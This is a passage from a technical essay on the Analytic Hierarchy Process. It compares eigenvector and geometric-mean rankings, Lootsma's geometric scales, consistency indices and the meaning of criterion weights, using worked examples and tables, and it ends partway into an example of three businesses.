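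In general, raising every entry of a matrix to the same small positive power brings it as close to consistency as one likes without changing the direction of any preference. The index falls towards zero, but the smallest possible number of contradictions stays the same. Furtado and Johnson conclude, like Tu and Wu before them, that closeness to order transitivity matters more than a low index. This holds for the direction of preferences, but the index still measures how inconsistent the ratios are, and those ratios enter the final scores.

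They also infer that it does not matter how inconsistent their simulated matrices are. This is correct for the geometric mean, because the power changes neither its ranking nor the direct preferences. But the eigenvector's ranking can change, as Calvo and Mazurek show, and it approaches the geometric mean's ranking as the power approaches zero, unless the geometric mean has ties. The table's gaps of about 2 to 5 percentage points, for four or more items, therefore come from highly inconsistent matrices and are likely to be smaller among matrices that Saaty would accept.

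Even when an order exists that contradicts none of the stated preferences, the eigenvector and the geometric mean may not find it. In the five-item matrix of Ishizaka and Siraj, b, a, c, e, d is such an order, since e is tied with both b and c, but both methods put a first.

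## Changing the scale while the judgements stay the same

Nobody knows exactly whether "somewhat better" means 2.7, 3 or 4 times as good, so it matters whether the ranking depends on the number chosen. In the multiplicative AHP, the order of the scores is the same whatever progression factor the analyst uses for the alternatives, but with the eigenvector method the order can change.

### Lootsma's proof

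On a geometric scale every judgement enters the regression as $\ln r_{jk}=\gamma\,\delta_{jk}$. The right side of each normal equation is then $\gamma$ times a sum of gradation indices, while the left side is linear in the unknowns $u_j=\ln v_j$ and does not contain $\gamma$. If $\bar u_j$ solves the equations for $\gamma=1$, then $\gamma\bar u_j$ solves them for any other value, apart from a constant that normalisation removes. The ratio of two single-criterion scores is therefore

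$$\frac{v_j}{v_k}=\exp\bigl(\gamma(\bar u_j-\bar u_k)\bigr).$$

It exceeds 1 exactly when $\bar u_j>\bar u_k$, for any positive $\gamma$. For a complete matrix, $\bar u_j$ is the average gradation index in row $j$. The argument also works when the person skips some pairs.

Lootsma then carries the result through to the final scores. If criterion $i$ has weight $c_i$, the weighted product gives

$$\frac{f_j}{f_k}=\prod_i\left(\frac{v_{ij}}{v_{ik}}\right)^{c_i}=\exp\Bigl(\gamma\sum_i c_i(\bar u_{ij}-\bar u_{ik})\Bigr).$$

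The sum does not contain $\gamma$, so changing $\gamma$ does not change the sum's sign or the order of $j$ and $k$. For the car buyer, A has an average index of 2 on reliability and −2 on price, and B has 0 on both. With weights of 2/3 for reliability and 1/3 for price, the sum is 2/3, and A's final score is $\exp(2\gamma/3)$ times B's.

| Scale for the alternatives | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
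| Short ($\gamma=0.5$) | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| Natural ($\gamma=\ln 2$) | 0.493 | 0.311 | 0.196 |
| Long ($\gamma=1$) | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 |

Changing the scale alters the gaps between the scores but not their order. In Lootsma's example, the nomination of a professor, the leading candidate's advantage over the second grows from 5.4 percentage points on the short scale to 11.0 on the long one. The effect can be much larger under a single criterion. For teaching ability, the weakest candidate's score falls from 9.0% to 1.6%. The size of the gaps makes no difference when choosing one car or one professor, but it matters a great deal when dividing a budget in proportion to the scores.

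The proof needs the criterion weights to stay fixed, and it needs the weighted product. Suppose the buyer adds the scores instead, and let $x=\exp(2\gamma)$ be the ratio for "somewhat better". Under each criterion the three scores are in the ratio $x:1:1/x$, so C beats B when

$$\frac{2}{3x}+\frac{x}{3}>1,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad (x-1)(x-2)>0 .$$

With a weighted sum, B comes second if "somewhat better" means less than 2, and C comes second if it means more than 2. Using the geometric mean is therefore not enough on its own to keep the final ranking the same when the scale changes.

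### Recodings that the proof does not cover

Changing $\gamma$ raises every entry of the comparison matrix to the same power, which leaves the geometric mean's ranking unchanged. Moving from Saaty's scale to the power scale, which squares his numbers, or to the square-root scale also raises every entry to the same power, so the ranking again stays the same. Moving from Saaty's scale to Lootsma's can change the ranking, because no single power converts one scale to the other. Turning 3 into 4 takes an exponent of 1.26, turning 5 into 16 takes 1.72, and turning 9 into 256 takes 2.52.

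In an example with four alternatives, a person judges A equal to B and somewhat better than both C and D. B is equal to C and much better than D, and C is somewhat better than D. On Saaty's scale, row A has the product 3 × 3 = 9 and row B has the product 7, so the geometric mean ranks A first. On any of Lootsma's scales, the gradation indices add up to 4 in row A and 6 in row B, so B ranks first. The judgements are not especially contradictory, since the geometric consistency index on Saaty's scale is 0.32, within the limit of 0.35. The ranking changes because two "somewhats" outweigh one "much" on Saaty's scale but not on Lootsma's, a difference to which Lootsma's theorem does not apply.

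Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013), in *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, explain that a recoding $f$ keeps every consistent matrix consistent only if $f(xy)=f(x)f(y)$, and that the continuous solutions of this equation are the powers. So the theorem covers every continuous change of scale that keeps consistent judgements consistent and preserves the direction of each preference. Brunelli and Fedrizzi also claim that only powers preserve reciprocity, which is too strong. Budescu, Crouch and Morera (1996), in *A Multi-Criteria Comparison of Response Scales and Scaling Methods in the AHP*, write Lootsma's scale as a function of Saaty's, $\exp(\gamma(r-1))$ for $r\ge1$ with reciprocals below 1. This function is continuous and preserves reciprocity, but it is not a power.

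### How the eigenvector's order can change

Saaty used the power transformation in 1977 to show that his results on consistency held for scales other than his own. Researchers later asked how it affects rankings. Genest, Lapointe and Drury (1993), in *On a proposal of Jensen for the analysis of ordinal pairwise preferences*, studied matrices that record only which item wins each comparison, with one number $a$ for every win and $1/a$ for every loss. The ranking given by the eigenvector can depend on $a$. Csató and Rónyai (2015), in *Incomplete Pairwise Comparison Matrices and Weighting Methods*, found the same dependence when some comparisons are missing.

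Petróczy and Csató (2019), in *Revenue allocation in Formula One*, turned the requirement into an axiom called *scale invariance*, which says that raising all entries to the same positive power must not change the ranking. The axiom adapts Fichtner's power invariance to rankings. Their application uses race results instead of verbal judgements. A racing team scores a "goal" against another whenever one of its cars finishes ahead of one of the other's, and in 2014 Mercedes scored 61 goals against Red Bull and conceded 14. The matrix entry is $(61/14)^\alpha$, and the organisers choose $\alpha$ according to how unequally they want to share the prize money. With the eigenvector, Williams receives more than McLaren for moderate values of $\alpha$ but less once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.5. It is hard to justify to Williams why a decision about overall inequality should move it behind McLaren. The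 two methods otherwise gave similar shares, and Petróczy and Csató call the effect of choosing between them marginal in this application.

Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, presented the effect as previously unrecognised, but their 2026 article credits the earlier work. Their example comes from a NASA manual on the Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit. Astronauts compared 20 features of its living quarters in pairs, recording only which feature was more important or that they tied. NASA coded a preference as 2 and a tie as 1. Among the first six features, the eigenvector ranks trash removal third with a weight of 0.163 and a room table fourth with 0.161. As the value for a preference rises, their order reverses somewhere between 3 and 4, and at 6 the table's weight is 0.146 and trash removal's is 0.137. The geometric mean gives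 the two features equal weights at every value, because each wins two comparisons, loses two and ties one.

Subtracting the eigenvector equations for the two rows shows why they swap. If $S$ is the number for a preference,

$$\lambda_{\max}(w_{\text{table}}-w_{\text{removal}})=(S-1)(w_{\text{removal}}-w_{\text{storage}})-\Bigl(1-\frac1S\Bigr)(w_{\text{toilet}}-w_{\text{table}}).$$

The first term favours the table because it beat trash removal, whereas trash removal's corresponding win was over the weaker trash storage. The second counts against the table because it lost to the top-ranked feature, an additional toilet, with which trash removal tied. At $S=2$ the terms are 0.024 and 0.035, and at $S=6$ they are 0.255 and 0.161. The eigenvector adds ratios, so a win can contribute any amount as $S$ grows, but a loss can never reduce the sum by more than the difference between 1 and 0. A larger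 $S$ therefore puts more emphasis on the items that an item beat and less on those it lost to.

Changing the scale can also change which item ranks first. In a matrix of five items from Calvo and Mazurek, item 1 beats item 5 and ties with the other three, while item 5 beats those three. When a preference is coded as 2, the eigenvector gives item 5 a weight of 0.262 and item 1 a weight of 0.241. When it is coded as 9, item 1 has 0.424 and item 5 has 0.319. If $S$ is the number that codes a preference, setting the two weights equal in the eigenvector equations gives $S+1/S=4$, so item 1 overtakes item 5 at $S=2+\sqrt3$, or about 3.73. The geometric mean ranks item 5 first for any $S$ above 1, because item 5 has three wins and one loss while item 1 has only one win and three ties.

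Two limits help to explain the pattern. For a small exponent $k$, $a^k$ is approximately $1+k\ln a$, so the matrix consists almost entirely of ones. The eigenvector weights then differ from equality in proportion to the row averages of the logarithms, which is exactly what the geometric mean ranks by. For a large exponent, Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, uses a result by Stéphane Gaubert and colleagues: the $k$-th roots of the eigenvector weights approach a vector $m$ that satisfies

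$$\lambda m_i=\max_j a_{ij}m_j ,$$

provided that this vector is unique. Only the largest term in each row still counts. As the exponent rises, the eigenvector thus moves from one ranking rule to a quite different one. Tran also proves that the eigenvector and the geometric mean can disagree to any extent: for four or more items and any two orders, some matrix produces the first order under one method and the second under the other.

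### Whether the eigenvector ought to be invariant

Tran does not treat this as a defect. An entry of 3 in a comparison matrix is a ratio with no unit, so one cannot convert it to other units as one converts metres to feet. On this view, the eigenvector is designed for ratios, and its sensitivity to raising the entries to a power shows only that it is unsuitable for data on differences. A defender of Saaty can add that if "moderately better" means 3, a matrix with 9 there records a different judgement, which may well deserve a different ranking.

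This is a good defence when the person states ratios directly. It is weaker for verbal answers, because the analyst has to convert the person's grade into a ratio. Lootsma's gradation index is data on differences in Tran's sense, and the experiments on what people mean by the labels give little reason to believe that one conversion is right for everybody. The astronauts said only which feature was more important, without grading the difference, so their answers give no reason to prefer 2 to 4.

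### How often the order changes

Calvo and Mazurek used simulation to estimate how often the order changes. For each size from three to nine items, they drew 5,000 random patterns in which each pair was equally likely to be a win for either item or a tie. They coded wins as 2, then as each whole number up to 9, and recorded a change if any of the higher codes gave a different eigenvector order from the one at 2. The last two columns cover matrices with a consistency ratio under 0.10 when a win is coded as 2.

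| Items | Order changes | Top item changes | Share under 0.10 | Order changes among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 60.9% | 10.6% | 61.1% | 52.3% |
| 7 | 79.6% | 12.1% | 63.7% | 77.6% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 13.9% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| 9 | 94.5% | 15.5% | 72.5% | 94.2% |

The zeros for three items were certain in advance, because the eigenvector and the geometric mean coincide at that size. For larger matrices, passing the consistency test does little to prevent changes in ranking. A common shortcut for the eigenvector, which normalises each column and averages the rows, does little to prevent them either. With nine items, its ranking changed in 95.9% of cases and its top item in 25.6%.

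Like Furtado and Johnson's figures for random matrices, these rates are weak evidence about real decisions. With only one strength of preference, many items also have nearly equal weights, so a small change can reverse their order. The count also rises with size for the trivial reason that more items form more pairs. Nine items form 36 pairs, and a change in one is enough to be counted. Calvo and Mazurek describe the equal chance of a tie as a neutral benchmark and report the same general pattern with fewer ties.

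Calvo and Mazurek calculated the consistency ratios only for the code of 2. Going from 2 to 3 multiplies every logarithm by 1.58 and the consistency index by roughly 2.5, so a matrix with a ratio of 0.09 at 2 would have a ratio of about 0.23 at 3. In the NASA example, the ratio likewise rises from 0.08 at 2 to about 0.2 at 3, before the two features swap. The table shows that the order can change at another coding even when the matrix passes at the first, but it does not show how often this happens when the matrix passes at both.

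In a second experiment, Calvo and Mazurek drew preferences of different strengths, between 1.2 and 9, and squared every entry. With nine items, the order changed in 94.8% of cases and the top item in 24.5%. But these matrices were extremely inconsistent. With seven items, none of the 5,000 matrices had a consistency ratio under 0.10, and in the most consistent quarter, with ratios from 0.13 to 0.46, the order still changed in 67.1% of cases. A similar study that coded real people's judgements in several ways would be more informative than either experiment.

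### Consistency limits depend on the scale

Oddly, the table also shows that 72.5% of the random patterns with nine items pass Saaty's test. This happens because his random index comes from entries as large as 9, and when no entry is larger than 2, even contradictory answers produce a small consistency index.

The opposite happens on a long scale. Suppose the buyer calls A somewhat better than B, B somewhat better than C, and A somewhat better than C. These answers clearly rank A first, B second and C third, though one might expect a stronger word for A over C. If "somewhat better" stands for the ratio $x$, the mismatch around the cycle is $p=x\cdot x/x=x$, and the formulas for three items give the two indices.

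| Scale | "Somewhat better" | Consistency ratio, random index 0.58 | Consistency ratio, scale's own random index | Geometric consistency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lootsma's scale for criteria | 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Short | 2.7 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Saaty's 1–9 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Natural | 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Long | 7.4 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.33 |

With the usual random index, the consistency ratio of the answers is just below the 0.10 limit on the short scale and well above it on the natural and long scales. The geometric consistency index is $(2\gamma)^2/3$, so it quadruples as $\gamma$ doubles from the short scale to the long one. Even on the short scale, it exceeds the limit of 0.31 for three items. The same verbal judgements pass both tests when they compare criteria, because REMBRANDT assigns them a smaller ratio.

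Recalculating the random index for each scale does not stop the consistency ratio from changing with the scale. For three items, the index can be calculated exactly. If $M$ is the mean of the cube roots of the 17 values on a scale, reciprocals included, the average consistency index of all possible matrices is $M^3-1$. This gives 0.52 for Saaty's scale, which is Hayashi's figure, but 4.6 for the natural scale and 25 for the long one. When the consistency index of the buyer's answers is divided by these numbers, the ratio falls as the scale lengthens, and on the long scale it is only a tenth of the limit. Random matrices on that scale contain so many huge entries that almost any human judgement looks consistent by comparison. A fixed random index has the opposite effect and makes the same answers look less consistent on longer scales.

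Real judgements show the first effect. Budescu and colleagues had 29 students compare five apartments or their attributes, and recoded the answers on seven scales. The mean consistency index was 0.31 on Saaty's scale, 0.28 on a geometric scale with a progression factor of √2, and 1.76 on Lootsma's natural scale, which has a factor of 2. Saaty's random index for five items is about 1.1, so by his standard the students' answers on the natural scale were less consistent than random ones. The study's measure of squared logarithmic residuals rose from 1.55 to 6.19 when $\gamma$ doubled, almost exactly the fourfold increase that the algebra requires.

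An index that rises with $\gamma$ is consistent with one of Brunelli and Fedrizzi's axioms, which requires that strengthening all preferences by a power greater than 1 never lowers the inconsistency, because stronger claims should not make a contradiction less visible. That is reasonable if the person has made stronger claims. If only the analyst's numerical coding of the answers has changed, a measure that ignores $\gamma$ is more suitable. They list one such measure, Barzilai's relative error, which is the share of the variation in the logarithms that the weights leave unexplained. The factor $\gamma^2$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the relative error for the buyer's three answers is 1/9 on every scale in the table. Like $R^2$, though, it depends on how widely the alternatives differ, so it offers no general limit either.

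### Tests of the two progression factors

Changing REMBRANDT's progression factor for alternatives does not change their ranking, but changing the factor for criteria can. *Scaling Transformation in the Rembrandt Technique* (Barfod and Leleur, 2013) varies each factor in turn in an appraisal of four possible links between Elsinore in Denmark and Helsingborg in Sweden: a tunnel for passenger trains, a tunnel for goods trains, a bridge for road and rail, and a bridge for road only. The appraisal used five criteria, including effects on towns and the robustness of the economic case.

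Barfod and Leleur first varied the factor for the alternatives from 1 to 5, keeping the factor for criteria at √2. The order of the alternatives never changed. Lootsma's theorem guarantees this, so the exercise was more a check of the arithmetic than a test of the ranking. The road and rail bridge scored 0.47 on the natural scale, against 0.40 for the road bridge, and 0.52 on the long scale. Barfod and Leleur advise against going far beyond the long scale's factor of 2.7, because the gaps between scores then seem too wide to them.

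They then fixed the factor for alternatives at 2 and varied the one for criteria. The two bridges swapped places at about 2.1. The reason is visible in the formula for the final scores. If $g$ is the progression factor for criteria and $\bar t_i$ is the average gradation index of criterion $i$, then $c_i$ is proportional to $g^{\bar t_i}$. Changing $g$ alters the criterion weights relative to one another, so the sum in the exponent can change sign. The road and rail bridge is 2 steps ahead on the regional economy and 3 on the transport network, level on ecology, and 2 steps behind on both towns and robustness. With the averages from their comparisons, it leads as long as

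$$2g^{0.4}+3g^{1.4}-2g^{-1}-2g^{2.2}>0 .$$

The last term grows fastest, so robustness rises from 36% of the total weight at $g=\sqrt2$ to a little over half at $g=2.1$, where the road bridge's advantage on that criterion determines the ranking.

In this case, the order stays the same for criteria factors up to 2.1, where "somewhat more important" already means a ratio of 4.4. The case therefore does not support Barfod and Leleur's inference that a factor above √2 is unsuitable for criteria in practice. They also tried criteria factors of 1.3, √2 and 1.6 in three other cases (a railway line, another fixed link and a set of bicycle projects), and none changed REMBRANDT's order. The factor can affect the order, but only a large change did so in these four appraisals.

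They recommend 1.7 for alternatives and √2 for criteria to users who want scores closer to those of the original AHP. The bridge case had suggested lowering the criteria factor to 1.3, but the railway case suggested a change in the opposite direction, so they kept √2. Closeness to the original AHP is a reason to choose 1.7 only if one already trusts the original's scores. By Lootsma's theorem, replacing 2 with 1.7 for the alternatives narrows the gaps between the scores without changing the ranking.

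## Judging the importance of criteria

The progression factor for criteria can change a ranking because it changes the criterion weights. These weights mean different things in the two methods, and Choo, Schoner and Wedley (1999) complain in *Interpretation of criteria weights in multicriteria decision making* that many decision makers and researchers have neglected such differences.

### Exchange rates and exponents

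In a weighted sum, the criterion weights determine how much of one normalised score makes up for a loss in another. With the original AHP's weights of 0.75 for reliability and 0.25 for price, a car that loses 0.01 on reliability needs another 0.03 on price to keep the same final score. The three cars' scores add up to one under each criterion, so a full unit of reliability is the reliability of all three cars together. Taken literally, a buyer who calls reliability three times as important as price has compared the cars' combined reliability with their combined merit on price. Choo and Wedley (2008), in *Comparing Fundamentals of Additive and Multiplicative Aggregation*, note that it may be hard to imagine an alternative that good. The unit also changes whenever an alternative is added or removed.

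The weights in a weighted product are exponents that determine how much a ratio under one criterion counts against a ratio under another. With weights of 2/3 for reliability and 1/3 for price, a car that is twice as good on reliability ties with one that is four times as good on price, because $2^{2/3}=4^{1/3}$. One step of the gradation index on reliability therefore offsets two steps on price.

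Lootsma (1996) defines relative importance in this way, as the rate at which relative gains under one criterion make up for relative losses under another. For small changes that leave the final score the same,

$$c_1\frac{ds_1}{s_1}+c_2\frac{ds_2}{s_2}=0 ,$$

so a 1% loss in the reliability score requires a gain of about 2% in the price score. This rate does not depend on the units of measurement or on how the cars perform under other criteria.

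Choo and Wedley think that an exponent has no direct practical meaning. If two alternatives differ on only one criterion, with scores $s_j$ and $s_k$, and a person judges $j$ to be $\varphi$ times as good as $k$ overall, the weight of that criterion is $\ln\varphi/\ln(s_j/s_k)$. They find no insight in this formula, but it becomes fairly simple on a geometric scale. If one car is six steps ahead on reliability, level on everything else and four steps ahead overall, reliability has a weight of 4/6, which is the share of the lead that remains in the overall judgement.

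Saaty and colleagues call weights in the exponent absurd because a low score under an unimportant criterion can produce a larger number than a high score under an important one. For instance, $0.2^{0.1}$ is 0.85 but $0.5^{0.9}$ is 0.54. Comparing these two numbers is not meaningful, because multiplying every alternative's score under the second criterion by 10 would turn 0.54 into 4.26 without changing the ranking. Only ratios between alternatives under the same criterion have a meaning.

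### The direct question and the missing range

In the original AHP, the buyer judges directly which of two criteria is more important, and by how much. According to Hayashi, Valerie Belton objected in 1986 that this question is poorly defined if it does not refer to levels of performance, so people may interpret it differently. Price matters much more if the cars differ by 20,000 guilders than if they differ by 300.

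Comparing the alternatives does not supply the missing information. Choo and Wedley give the example of three objects with prices in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. The objects could cost 2, 3 and 4 dollars or 200, 300 and 400 dollars, and the matrix of price ratios would be the same. Only the criterion weight can reflect how much more the second set of differences matters, so the person has to know the actual prices when judging importance. This applies to both the weighted product and the weighted sum. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concludes that the original AHP produces arbitrary rankings when it sets the weights at higher levels of the hierarchy independently of the levels below.

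A defender of the direct question can reply that people do not judge importance in the abstract. The buyer has three cars in mind and knows roughly how far apart their prices are. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports an experiment in which 407 people, most of them students, used the internet to evaluate jobs they might take, on two to five criteria of their own choice. Only some of them saw the worst and best levels under each criterion when they answered the AHP questions. On the 1–9 scale, the most important criterion received on average 3.93 times the weight of the second when the ranges were visible and 3.76 times when they were not. The researchers found no effect of showing the ranges on this scale or the balanced scale.

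The result is consistent with the reply, but also with people ignoring the ranges altogether. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen acknowledge both explanations, since all the participants had dealt with the ranges elsewhere in the experiment. They also cite studies that varied the ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that people using SMART did not adjust their weights properly, and Fischer found the same for weights assigned directly. Having the alternatives in mind therefore doesn't seem to be enough to correct this.

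The reply also fits poorly with the distinction Saaty and colleagues draw between the importance of a criterion and the scaling constants of utility theory, which depend on the alternatives. If the answer is sound only because the buyer is thinking of these three cars, it is closer to a scaling constant, and the analyst should ask again when the cars change.

Salo and Hämäläinen recommend rewording the AHP's questions so that they refer to differences in value between alternatives. They consider it unclear how far people's intuitive answers to the standard question already refer to such differences. Hayashi prefers *swing weighting*, in which the person imagines an alternative at its worst level under every criterion and chooses which criterion to raise to its best level first. The person gives that improvement 100 points and the others fewer. He points out that replacing the 1–9 scale does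 not solve the problem of ranges, and this is true of Lootsma's scales too.

### Lootsma's trade-off question

To remedy this, Lootsma defines importance through a choice between two alternatives, real or imaginary. Suppose car A is better than car B on reliability by $\delta$ steps of the gradation index, and B is better than A on price by the same number of steps. The buyer judges the two cars on both criteria together and prefers A by $\theta$ steps. If the buyer is indifferent, $\theta$ is zero and the criteria are equally important.

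Let $\omega$ be the ratio of reliability's weight to price's. When only these two criteria count, their weights are $\omega/(\omega+1)$ and $1/(\omega+1)$, and the weighted product gives

$$\exp\Bigl(\gamma\delta\,\frac{\omega}{\omega+1}\Bigr)\exp\Bigl(-\gamma\delta\,\frac{1}{\omega+1}\Bigr)=\exp(\gamma\theta).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\gamma$ leaves $\delta(\omega-1)=\theta(\omega+1)$, so

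$$\omega=\frac{\delta+\theta}{\delta-\theta}.$$

If A is much more reliable ($\delta=6$), B is much cheaper, and the buyer weakly prefers A overall ($\theta=2$), the ratio of the weight of reliability to the weight of price is $(6+2)/(6-2) = 2$. The multiplicative AHP gives this value to "somewhat more important". The ratio does not depend on the scale parameter $\gamma$, so it is the same on the short, natural and long scales.

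The buyer must judge the two criteria in isolation. Suppose that reliability and price have weights of 0.4 and 0.2, other criteria share the remaining 0.4, and the cars tie on those. Under the weighted product, A is then ahead by only 6 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 steps. If the buyer reported that overall preference, the inferred ratio of the two weights would be (6 + 1.2)/(6 − 1.2) = 1.5, although the true ratio is 2.

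### From trade-offs to the √2 scale

The ratio can take only certain values, because $\delta$ and $\theta$ are whole numbers. The table shows these values for the four main grades of preference. A negative $\theta$, which means the buyer prefers B, gives the reciprocals.

| Preference under each criterion | $\theta=0$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\delta=2$) | 1 | 3 | | | | | | |
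| Definite ($\delta=4$) | 1 | 1.67 | 3 | 7 | | | | |
| Strong ($\delta=6$) | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 | | |
| Very strong ($\delta=8$) | 1 | 1.29 | 1.67 | 2.2 | 3 | 4.33 | 7 | 15 |

B's advantage on price makes the overall preference for A weaker than the preference for A on reliability alone, so $\theta$ stays below $\delta$. The largest possible ratio is therefore 15, when a very strong preference under one criterion almost completely overrides an equally strong opposite preference under the other. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in a Decision Tree*, Lootsma rounds this to 16 and assigns it to "vastly more important". He assumes that importance has as many grades as preference and that the values of the importance grades form a geometric sequence. The main grades become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with reciprocals down to 1/16. Allowing for hesitation between grades makes the progression factor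 √2.

The upper limit depends on the size of the steps. If the buyer could answer $\theta=7.5$, the largest ratio would be 31 instead of 15. Lootsma obtains the ratio of 2 for "somewhat more important" by spacing the grades evenly between the extremes, so the trade-offs do not show that people who use the phrase mean that ratio. Under the formula, his values imply that the person should keep one third of the original preference ($\theta=\delta/3$) when the first criterion is somewhat more important, and three fifths when it is definitely more important. Lootsma concedes that the model is difficult to prove correct and claims only that it seems plausible.

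He also infers that there is a single scale for criteria, so varying it in a sensitivity analysis makes no sense. This goes too far. A ratio of weights taken from an actual trade-off is independent of $\gamma$, but the number assigned to a verbal answer still depends on the rounding and the even spacing, so Barfod and Leleur had good reason to test other factors.

The internet experiment gives some support for using smaller numbers to compare criteria. In the two groups that used the 1–9 scale, the most important criterion outweighed the second by average factors of 3.76 and 3.93 in the AHP, but by only 1.45 and 1.23 in swing weighting. An answer of 4 on Saaty's scale, midway between two main grades, becomes about 2.8 on the √2 scale, which is closer to the swing-weighting ratios but still about twice as large. However, 62% of the participants used only multiples of ten in swing weighting,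 so those ratios may partly reflect a preference for round numbers.

SMART uses the same factor to turn direct grades into weights. Lootsma illustrates this with six criteria for the site of a nuclear power plant, for which he had only an order of importance. He graded them from 4 for biological impact to 9 for cost. Each extra grade point multiplies the weight by √2, so biological impact receives 0.059 and cost 0.335. Many other sets of weights would fit the same order.

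### What the procedure assumes

Lootsma's common range of desirability is also meant to keep the weights from depending on the original ranges of price or reliability. People do not have to agree on those ranges, as long as the strength of their feelings varies between the same limits under each criterion. In the Dutch electricity debates, feelings about nuclear safety went beyond those limits. If "much safer" stood for twelve steps of desirability instead of six, the exponent for safety would have to double to compensate, and the weight would again depend on the range.

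Even when the assumption holds, the scores depend on the buyer's minimum price. In the earlier example, raising that minimum from 18,000 to 20,000 guilders increases the ratio between two cars from 2.15 to 4. With the same exponent, the difference in price counts for about 1.8 times as many steps. This is right if the buyer's feelings changed with the minimum, but otherwise price needs a smaller weight. Anyone judging the importance of price therefore needs to know where the range begins.

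The procedure also requires that the buyer's preference between the two cars does not depend on how they perform under the remaining criteria. However, a buyer might care less about reliability if both cars came with a long guarantee. The weighted product formula makes the substitution rate independent of the other criteria, but this does not show that buyers think that way.

Finally, Lootsma assumes that the ratio of importance does not vary with $\delta$. An analyst can check this by asking about pairs of cars that differ by different amounts. For a ratio of 3, $\theta$ should be 2 when $\delta$ is 4, and 4 when $\delta$ is 8. If the buyer has a weak preference ($\theta=2$) both times, the implied ratio falls from 3 to 1.67, and no single exponent describes the buyer's judgements. Small differences are also unsuitable for this question because they limit the possible answers. When $\delta$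 is 2, the buyer can express equal importance or a ratio of 3 in favour of reliability, but not a ratio of 2.

### Back to a direct question

In practice Lootsma dropped the full procedure because he thought it rather complicated and decision makers seemed able to judge importance without considering how the alternatives performed. In the simplified version, decision makers are given an explanation of relative importance and then compare the criteria verbally, "possibly keeping in mind" the trade-off interpretation. The question is then nearly the same as in the original AHP, but the answers are recorded on a different scale.

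This largely brings back Belton's objection. The trade-off gives the weight a definite meaning, but a buyer who answers without thinking of a trade-off may mean something else, and the √2 scale cannot correct that. Choo and Wedley accuse supporters of the multiplicative method of criticising the AHP's ambiguous weights while neglecting the wording of their own question. They are wrong about Lootsma's theory, in which he derives the wording from the weighted product, but right about the simplified procedure. An analyst could keep the direct question and use a few trade-offs to check the answers. For example, a buyer who calls reliability "somewhat more important" than price should weakly prefer a much more reliable car to a much cheaper one.

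Lootsma also uses the constant substitution rate to defend having one group judge the criteria and another assess the alternatives. This is convenient, but the first group still needs to know what "much cheaper" means in the particular decision. Otherwise the two groups may use the same words for different amounts, which is the problem Dyer describes.

### Hierarchies with more than two levels

Lootsma warns about deeper hierarchies because his definition of importance compares two alternatives under two criteria and does not extend to subcriteria. He thinks the original AHP builds such hierarchies "audaciously". In the Finnish power plant decision, for example, someone had to compare the national economy with health, safety and environment, and both criteria stood for several subcriteria. A given lead on "the national economy" is hard to interpret before the subcriteria have been combined.

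One way around the difficulty is to compare the lowest-level criteria with one another, as Hayashi does, using explicit ranges of performance. He then adds the weights below each higher criterion to get its weight. He works with a weighted sum, but exponents in a weighted product add up in the same way, so one could use Lootsma's trade-off question to find the lowest-level weights. This approach requires more comparisons. The nine subcriteria in the Finnish hierarchy form 36 pairs, although the person could skip some.

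## Combining the scores by a sum or a product

Once the analyst has the single-criterion scores $s_{ij}$ (alternative $j$ under criterion $i$) and the criterion weights $c_i$, which add up to one, one calculation remains for a single decision maker. The original AHP takes the weighted arithmetic mean of each alternative's scores, and the multiplicative AHP takes their weighted geometric mean:

$$S_j=\sum_i c_i\,s_{ij},\qquad P_j=\prod_i s_{ij}^{\,c_i}.$$

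Doubling all the criterion weights doubles every weighted sum, but normalisation undoes this. The same change squares every weighted product, which keeps the order of the alternatives but widens the ratios between their scores.

### How far apart the two averages lie

For a single alternative, write each score as $s_i=P\,e^{d_i}$, so that $d_i$ is the distance of its logarithm from $\ln P$. By the definition of $P$, the weighted average of these distances is zero. Using $e^{d}\approx 1+d+d^2/2$,

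$$S=P\sum_i c_i e^{d_i}\approx P\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\sum_i c_i d_i^2\Bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln S-\ln P\approx\tfrac12\sum_i c_i d_i^2 .$$

The right-hand side is half the weighted variance of the log scores. It is zero for an alternative with the same score under every criterion and grows as the scores become more uneven, so adding favours uneven alternatives more than multiplying does.

The choice between a sum and a product matters more on a long scale than on a short one, because the gap between them grows with the ratio between an alternative's scores. If two criteria have equal weight and an alternative scores twice as high under one as under the other, its sum exceeds its product by 6%. If it scores nine times as high, the excess is 67%. At a ratio of 16, which stands for one definite preference on Lootsma's natural scale, the sum is more than twice the product.

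The sum and the product rank two alternatives differently only if the one with the larger product has much more even scores than the other. The two rules agree when all the scores are close together or when both alternatives have about equally uneven scores. Wu and Cui (2009) prove in *Evaluative Criteria for Aggregation Rules in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* that the rules also agree when one alternative is at least as good as the other under every criterion and better under at least one.

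In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty and Vargas (2012) use a cruder approximation, $P\approx1+\sum c_i\ln s_i\approx\sum c_i s_i$, to show that the two rules give similar results when the scores are near 1. This approximation drops the squared terms, which cause the disagreements. Saaty and Vargas warn against treating the rules as interchangeable, because Saaty and Hu found that the two can rank alternatives differently even when every judgement is consistent.

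### Three businesses and one currency

Suppose three small businesses earn money from sales and from repairs. The amounts are in thousands of euros a month.

| Business | Sales | Repairs | Total | Geometric mean | Final score, weighted sum | Final score, weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
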